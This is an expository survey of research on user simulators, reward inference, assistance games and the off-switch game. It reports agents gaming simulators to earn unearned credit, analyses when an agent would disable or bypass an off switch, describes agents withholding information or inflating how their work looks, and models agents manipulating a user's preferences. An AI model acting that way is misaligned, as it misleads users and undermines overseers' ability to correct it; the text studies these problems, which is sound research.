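A reward based on the final state of the database can be right even when it does not match the customer's satisfaction. A customer cannot see the database and may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong booking. The agent can also earn a reward of 1 by correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids, even though the customer does not get what they wanted. But the reward can be 0 when the agent solves the problem in an acceptable way that the designers did not anticipate. An agent trained only on this reward has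 no incentive to save the customer time or effort unless doing so helps it reach the right database state.

The simulated customer's ratings are not a good substitute for people's ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But training on real users' approval risks teaching the agent to manipulate them.

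### Assistants that differ only in their simulator

Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that simulators distort tests, but an agent might still learn something useful from an unrealistic user. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small, 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators. They kept everything else the same, including the two language models that scored each conversation. The scoring models had access to the simulated user's intent, which the assistant had to infer.

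All the main simulators started from the same model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers instructed the simplest version to play a user with a given intent. A second version opened with a message written by a real user, and a third also received a description of a personality, such as an impatient one. They trained the last version further to predict what users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

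They first compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, with different language models as judges. They also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The last two columns of the table give scores out of 100 from the judges used in training.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against original assistant on WildBench | Score with simple role-player | Score with simulator fitted to real users |
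|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Simple role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real opening message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personality | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fitted to real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A developer who tested only with the simple role-player would conclude that all four trained assistants were about equally good. With the fitted simulator, the best and worst differed by almost 10 points, and the differences between assistants grew as conversations went on. This resembles results from games, where agents trained only with skilled copies of themselves did poorly with people.

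WildBench somewhat favours the fitted simulator because its requests come from the same collection as the simulator's training data, although the researchers kept the two sets separate. In the more important test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each of at least five turns, they chose the better reply and continued the conversation from it. The assistant trained with the simple role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. The 95% confidence intervals for both figures lie above 50%.

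The role-player's assistant scored 12 points higher than the original when both were tested with the fitted simulator, but people did not prefer it. Some of that gain may reflect the judges' preferences, since the same judges had scored the assistant during training. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator ranked these assistants correctly, but a higher score in such a test does not guarantee that an assistant is better for people.

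Participants in this study did only writing tasks, and they did not compare assistants trained with the two more elaborate role-players, which had done better on WildBench. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's advantage over the simple role-player was largest in creative writing and was not statistically significant in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. The result may therefore not apply to an agent that mostly writes software, or to much larger assistants.

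A fitted simulator also learns how people responded to particular agents. The users in the training data were talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people who expect an agent to ask good questions may give it shorter requests. Suh and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing assistants on a second simulator, fitted to later conversations with other assistants. The assistant trained with the first simulator still did best, scoring 82.8 points against 76.8 for the runner-up. But no simulator built from old conversations can show how people would react to a policy that no agent had yet followed. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

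### Matching the variety among users

Averages can hide differences between people. If 29% of customers' messages are very short, a simulator can match that figure by making every customer terse now and then, even if some real customers are always terse and others never are. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the full range of real and simulated users' behaviour rather than just averages.

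They took 5,000 programming conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted these into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, two measures of the gap are

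$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

The first measure is large when the simulator misses behaviour that is common among people, and the second when it produces behaviour that is rare among them. Suppose there are only two clusters, and 30% of real users but 1% of simulated ones are terse. With natural logarithms, the first measure is 0.78 and the second 0.31, because the simulator's main fault is that it produces too few terse users. The researchers also reported the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and so increases with either fault.

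Between two sets of real users with similar goals, this divergence was 0.028 for programming and 0.020 for writing. The lowest figures for any single simulator were 0.246 for programming and 0.411 for writing. The writing figure came from UserLM-8b, whose training data overlapped with the test conversations. The best simulator without that advantage, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.466 on writing. In programming, Gemini did not reproduce terse, businesslike users, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that real users seldom wrote.

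Picking one of two simulators at random for each conversation helped a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together reached 0.226 on programming. The improvement was small partly because many simulators behave alike. For the same reason, an agent that does well with several simulators has not necessarily dealt with different kinds of user.

The method depends on a language model to describe behaviour, but 15 people who checked the clusters correctly identified which of three descriptions came from a different cluster 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A more serious limitation is that the study did not train or test any agents, so it cannot show which missing behaviours do the most harm.

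### Why a better model can be a worse user

All three studies found that more capable models do not reliably imitate people better, even though they can follow more detailed instructions and have a better grasp of how people think. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, only OpenAI's models consistently became more realistic users as they became better assistants. Suh and colleagues replaced their role-player with newer models, one of them more than twice as large, and the resulting assistants did not improve significantly. Mehri and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was closer to real users than one with 70 billion.

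A likely reason is that developers train assistants to be clear, complete and polite, which is often the opposite of how people write to them. In a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small model was closer to real users before this training than after. A larger simulator did help when it learned from real users. On WildBench, the assistant trained with a fitted simulator of 32 billion parameters beat the original assistant 75.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a simulator of 7 billion.

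Understanding users and writing like them are different skills. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of search engines, a strong model's judgements of passage relevance produced nearly the same ranking of search systems as human assessors' did. But when the same model played a user, it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions could not close the gap in behaviour, but changing the model's weights did.

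Zhou and colleagues also had limited success when they instructed a simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only 50 tasks and one model, so better instructions may still work.

Real conversations record only one of the many ways a user could have answered, so it is unclear what a simulator trained on them should imitate. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a judge model cannot easily distinguish its reply from something the real user would have written, rather than for matching the recorded reply.

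### Agents that exploit the simulator

An agent that trains with one simulator for long enough can learn that simulator's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared two settings of the same simulated user, one that responded almost identically each time and one that varied more. The agent trained with the predictable user earned more reward in training but did worse when other models played the user.

The problem can be worse when the simulator also assigns the reward. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026), one small model both simulated the user and scored the agent. Agents learned to send it long, confusing answers until it revealed hidden information or gave them credit they had not earned. When GPT-4o replaced the small model for testing, an agent trained with an existing method kept only about 15% of its training reward. An agent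 trained with the paper's method, which discourages such behaviour, kept 57.5%.

In October 2026, Phan and colleagues reported results for MIMESIS, a simulator trained on millions of messages from real users. For 2,155 conversations, users also explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Phan and colleagues found 13 kinds of awkward behaviour in these conversations, most often judging an answer by a standard that the user had never mentioned, and rewarded the simulator for reproducing them. The researchers then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user and tested them with nine other simulators. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. The agents were not tested with people, which Suh and colleagues' experiment shows is an important limitation.

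*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) raises doubts about the measures themselves. The researchers deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by giving it the wrong goal or telling it to approve broken work, and checked whether existing measures gave it a lower score. A version of the User-Sim Index's behavioural measures detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six. An index that compares average habits can miss such faults, since a customer with the wrong goal can be as polite and brief as one with the right goal. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the measures and the faults.

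They also found such failures in simulators that nobody had tampered with. One simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent produced the image files and the other only wrote prompts for generating them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers then had six simulators replay 351 real sessions in which people used agents to make things such as web apps and games. No simulator was best on every measure. MIMESIS had the lowest overall score, although it had done best on most of the tests in its own paper. It received only the agent's messages, which may have disadvantaged it in tasks where users inspect files.

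The simulator whose ratings best reproduced real users' ranking of nine agents put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs in the right order. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall got about 26 right. A developer choosing between agents may therefore need a different simulator from one who wants realistic conversations, and either simulator can still rank agents wrongly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking stays the same.

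## A reward function that only the person knows

A developer who writes a user simulator also writes the user's goal, so the training program can check whether the agent achieved it. A real user's goal is in their head, and they often could not write it down. With a real user, the agent's score therefore depends on a reward function it cannot read, and its main evidence about that function is the person's behaviour.

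### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. It has an advantage over simple imitation because a reward function carries over to new situations. A delivery robot that copies a courier's path around a wet patch learns a route through only one corridor. If it infers that the courier wants to avoid wet floors, it can use this in any building.

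More than one reward function always fits a person's behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A more worrying case is a reward function of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. More data reduces other ambiguities. A courier may take the left-hand corridor because it is shorter or because it is quieter, and watching the courier in other buildings would help to show which.

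The agent also needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a reward function leads to behaviour. As Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most methods assume that the person is optimal or noisily optimal (for example, Boltzmann-rational), but the true relationship between reward and behaviour is far more complicated.

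### A reward and its opposite

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an agent can infer if it does not know how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's biases. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a person with policy $\pi_H$ if $p(R)=\pi_H$. For example, at least four pairs fit an office worker who makes coffee every morning and never tea.

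| Planner | Reward function | Description of the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | $R$: coffee is good | Likes coffee and gets it |
| Picks the worst option | $-R$: coffee is bad | Hates coffee and always chooses badly |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and makes coffee anyway |
| Picks the best option | 1 for whatever the worker does | Never makes a mistake |

Each pair reproduces the worker's whole policy, so watching the worker in more situations cannot show which pair is right. An agent would fetch coffee if it acted on the first pair and pour it away if it acted on the second. Under the third, nothing it did would matter, and under the fourth it would help the worker repeat every mistake. With no assumption about the planner, every reward function is possible. Whatever policy the agent then follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least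 half the worst possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Turning $(p,R)$ into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so a reward function and its negative come out about equally simple. The third row does at least as well. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by applying $p$ to $R$, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores the reward. For every pair that fits, therefore,

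$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of those few lines.

A realistic description of the worker is probably longer, because it has to record where people err and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the sizes of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational, but the problem of $R$ and $-R$ does not depend on it.

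One reply is that complexity depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the realistic pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their example is a language with that pair built in. Another reply is to ask the worker, but the answer is just more behaviour to interpret. A worker who says "I like coffee" might dislike it and reliably say the opposite of what they want. People's reports about their own values also change with details such as the order of the questions.

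Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the second row of the table. Ruling out the fourth row takes an assumption about the kinds of mistakes people make. Learning those mistakes from data has proved hard. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties.

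### When the human model is slightly wrong

In practice, the human model that designers assume is somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much such errors affect the inferred reward. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward function, $\tilde\theta$ the parameters that the agent infers, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the agent's model of it. They first showed that when actions are continuous, then for any set of observations there is a person for whom $\pi^*$ is arbitrarily close to $\tilde\pi$ but $\tilde\theta$ is far from $\theta^*$. To prove this, they altered the person's policy at exactly the actions that the agent had observed. They think a real person's policy is unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

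Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the parameters, with curvature of at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

so halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward. In their experiments, with gridworlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. This was also true of a bias that they derived from real people's play.

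The bound is weak when $c$ is small, which happens when choices reveal little about the size of a reward. If option A is worth 5 points more than option B, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ chooses A 99.3% of the time. If habit raises this to 99.9%, an agent unaware of the habit infers a difference of 6.9 points. It would then wrongly give up 6 points to get A, even though the person's behaviour barely changed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly which deviations keep the error below a given threshold, and concludes that very mild ones can cause very large errors. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' optimism, because a guarantee has to cover unlucky cases as well as typical ones.

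The kind of error matters too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an agent that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they do not see a large one further away. An agent that assumes they saw both concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. If the agent knows the bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. Someone who never errs always chooses the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 point or by 10, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ chooses it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point and almost always when it is 10.

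An agent can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. If the office worker makes tea because the coffee has run out, but the agent thinks there was coffee, it wrongly infers from a rational choice that the worker prefers tea to coffee. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied such errors, some of which are catastrophic.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in the plan of inferring someone's reward function and then optimising it. First, the agent could adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that notices that somebody wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Its objective should always be the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as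 if nobody were learning from them. Someone who wants a robot to make the coffee would teach it better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare supplies are and letting it try.

They therefore defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game. It is a stochastic game in which the agent and the person share one reward function, $R(s,a,h;\theta)$. Chance picks the parameters $\theta$ from a distribution that both know, but only the person sees the result. Both then try to maximise

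$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,h_t;\theta)\Big].$$

If the designer fixes the person's policy as $\pi_H(h\mid s,\theta)$, the game becomes a POMDP with $\theta$ as part of the hidden state. The agent updates its belief about $\theta$ from what the person does, just as a car can update its belief about whether a driver is distracted. But here $\theta$ also determines what the agent's own actions are worth, so the agent has a reason to watch, ask or wait.

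Fixing the person's policy leaves out the possibility that they adapt it to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If $\theta$ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 points to gain 3.2 from the robot's work. Designers should therefore expect people to act less efficiently when they know that a robot is learning from them.

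To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator who does not know $\theta$ and tells both parties in advance what to do, including what the person should do for each value of $\theta$. This is again a POMDP, with one hidden state for every combination of a world state and a value of $\theta$. But the coordinator has a huge number of possible instructions. With five actions for the person and ten values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$, nearly ten million, for the person alone at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Its method also works for people who are not fully rational. In its solutions to larger games, the person teaches and the robot interprets the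 person's actions as teaching.

### The off-switch game

The same framework can model whether an agent would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent can take an action at once, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never made mistakes would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is worth more only because the person's decision depends on the action's value. If lightning instead triggered the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

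If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6\times 10\,(1-e)-0.4\times 10\,e = 6-10e,$$

which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when $e$ reaches 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability $p$ of at least one half, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p-e)$. Deferring is then better only if $e<1-p$, in other words if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

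The agent therefore defers less as it learns. At $p=0.99$, it defers only to people who err less than 1% of the time, and an agent with no uncertainty gains nothing by deferring to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that an agent which really knows what somebody wants should prevent their mistakes. That is reasonable if the agent's certainty is justified, but people most need an off switch when the agent is certain without justification.

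Suppose an agent puts $p$ at 0.99 when 0.6 would be accurate, and the person errs 5% of the time. The agent values acting at 9.8 and deferring at 9.4, so it acts. With the accurate figure, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. Even if the person objected, the overconfident agent would consider the action good with probability 0.84 and attribute the objection to error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers must represent the agent's uncertainty about the reward function accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct. Exaggerating the uncertainty to be safe makes the agent less effective, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A broad prior helps only if it includes the true reward function, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

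Deferring to people also means interrupting them. In the first example, deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is no longer worthwhile if each request reduces their reward by more than 4 points.

### When each side sees only part

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows which of the two versions its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

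| Score if the code runs | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a person with version 2.0 should agree, and a person with version 1.0 should refuse because running the code would score −1 on average. Always waiting therefore scores 1 point on average. The agent does better, averaging 7/4 points, if it runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So even an agent that shares a perfectly rational person's goals should sometimes bypass the off switch.

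If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person a little more information, or adding a channel that carries only short messages, makes the best agent defer less.

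An agent may also have reasons to withhold information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identified three that apply even when the agent fully shares the person's goals. One is to signal something that only the agent knows through its choice of what to hide. They proved that an optimal agent must sometimes do this, even when the person plays optimally and another action would have the same effects without hiding anything. But if interference is judged over the agent's whole policy instead of its single actions, there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. Another reason is to learn what the person prefers. An agent that covers up the prices of two laptops can learn from the person's choice which one they like better. This reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can simply tell the agent what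 they prefer.

The remaining reason to withhold information arises when the person is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose option A is better than B by 1 point in half of cases and by 7 in the rest. With $\beta=1$, a person who knows which case applies chooses A 73% of the time in the first and nearly always in the second, and gains 3.86 points on average. A person who knows only the average advantage of 4 chooses A 98% of the time and gains 3.93. An agent that took the model literally would therefore not tell the person which case applies. The benefit of withholding this is tiny and depends on the exact form of the noise, so it seems a poor reason to hide anything from a real person.

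*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) showed that training an agent on ratings from evaluators who see only part of what it does can cause two problems. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it puts too much effort into making good work visible. In an assistance game, the reward depends on $\theta$ instead of on ratings, so the agent gets no reward for looking good. But this helps in training only if the true reward can be calculated, which is possible when the designer has simulated the person and chosen $\theta$.

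### Building houses in Minecraft

Early work solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block or air, and only the person sees the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any moment.

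The researchers began with a fixed human model that imitated people, which turned the game into a POMDP. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in response to reward. An agent trained this way could build a house from a known plan, but it was almost useless as an assistant. Its reward depended partly on the human model's actions, and even a sensible guess about the plan often lost a point. Early in training, most of its placements were wrong, so it learned to do little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers point out that this could teach it to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

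Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game, these depend on the person's next action and on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, or heads:

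- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates the future reward;
- a reward head, which gives a probability for each type of block in each cell of the plan;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

During the search, the program samples the person's actions from the last head and averages the reward over the plans that the third head predicts are possible. In tests with houses that were not in the training data, the program did far better than PPO.

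| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did equally well without any search at test time, so the improvement does not come from extra computation during play.

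To choose a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. People built alone in half the sessions and had an experienced player as assistant in the other half. The team compared eight models. Two maximised reward. Three imitated the recordings, one using the solo sessions, one the assisted sessions and one both. The other three, known as piKL models, each combined one of the imitation models with planning, much like the best Diplomacy agents. In the table, a lower prediction error is better, and the ideal model builds at the same speed as people.

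| Human model | Prediction error, alone | Prediction error, with help | Built after 5 min | Built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, with help | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, with help | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
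| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward maximisers predicted people badly and built much too fast. The imitation models predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL models predicted actions nearly as well and built at about the same speed as people. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the others, the piKL models also produced the best assistants. A model's accuracy on single actions was therefore not enough to show how useful it was for training an assistant.

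In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove other blocks of the same kind.

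The comparison probably favours assistance games somewhat. The imitation-trained assistant had first learned what people tend to build from 10,000 simulated sessions, but it had only nine recordings of an expert helping and might have done better with more recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test training from human ratings, because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, on its own. Still, the result shows that assistance games can be solved outside toy problems, contrary to an old complaint.

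### Language models that ask or act

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating a conversation as an assistance game, with messages as actions and a written description of the user's task as $\theta$. Traditional assistance games assume a fixed list of possible goals, which no one can write for a chatbot. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) therefore uses a language model to propose goals in words and revise them during the conversation. In three domains, tracking goals explicitly helped the agent follow users' preferences.

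Without such help, models may not notice that they lack information. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026) gave Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models a person's plan and part of the person's goal, such as putting block 5 on block 1, and had them work out the rest. On average they identified well under half of it, and none asked a question.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that calculates whether a question is worth asking. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. The agent then simulates the user's answers, estimates how much better it could act after each, and subtracts the burden on the user. It asks only if doing so still comes out better than acting immediately.

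Unlike most earlier methods, this one also allows for users who correct the agent afterwards. In the earlier example, the user has two equally likely audiences for a blog post. The right post is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 4, and asking a question loses 1 point, so asking first is worth 9. If the user can correct a wrong draft at a loss of 1 point, writing immediately is worth 9.5, because half the time no correction is necessary. If a wrong draft wastes 3 points of the user's time, writing immediately is worth 8.5, and the agent should ask.

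In a test with simulated household tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences. An agent fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, despite asking about five times as many questions. Always asking was also about 6 percentage points worse. In a second test, with ambiguous factual questions, the method asked for fewer clarifications when users could correct its answers, whereas the alternatives asked for more. Standard reasoning models asked very few questions when their reasoning effort was set above low. They apparently used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one interpretation of the request.

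All the users in these tests were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name testing with real users as the next step. They gave the agent a model of the user that differed from the one in the test, so it could not rely on an exact match. An agent that trains with a simulator can find easier ways to learn $\theta$ than asking good questions. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to ask whether the user had anything else to add, because the cooperative simulator answered by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

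*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that doesn't infer the programmer's goal. The assistant learns to complete code that a language model can easily predict, and leaves less predictable decisions to the programmer. Training requires only records of people working alone, with no reward function from the person. But a common bug can be as predictable as correct code, and the assistant can't tell them apart without considering what the programmer is trying to achieve.

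## Preferences that the agent can change

An assistance game lets the agent learn what the person wants, but it assumes that this stays the same. People's preferences change, and an agent that deals with someone every day can help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both requests. If its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

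### Reward functions that move

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), $(S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta)$. The new element is $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the agent does, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and the transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ describes how both the person and the world change.

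A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected sum of $R_\theta$ over the whole run, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

To say that an agent influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the agent never acts. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities, relative to inaction, of the sequences of cognitive states they might go through. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy optimal under it influences the person. The definition does not depend on intentions, so it includes changes that are side effects.

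### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob starts with no wish to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the agent can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the agent's actions differently.

| | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
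| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the agent never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the agent always to show it. No policy is optimal for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the agent maximises the sum of the scores that Bob gives at the time. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy content at every step loses 100 points once and then earns 100 a step, which makes

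$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

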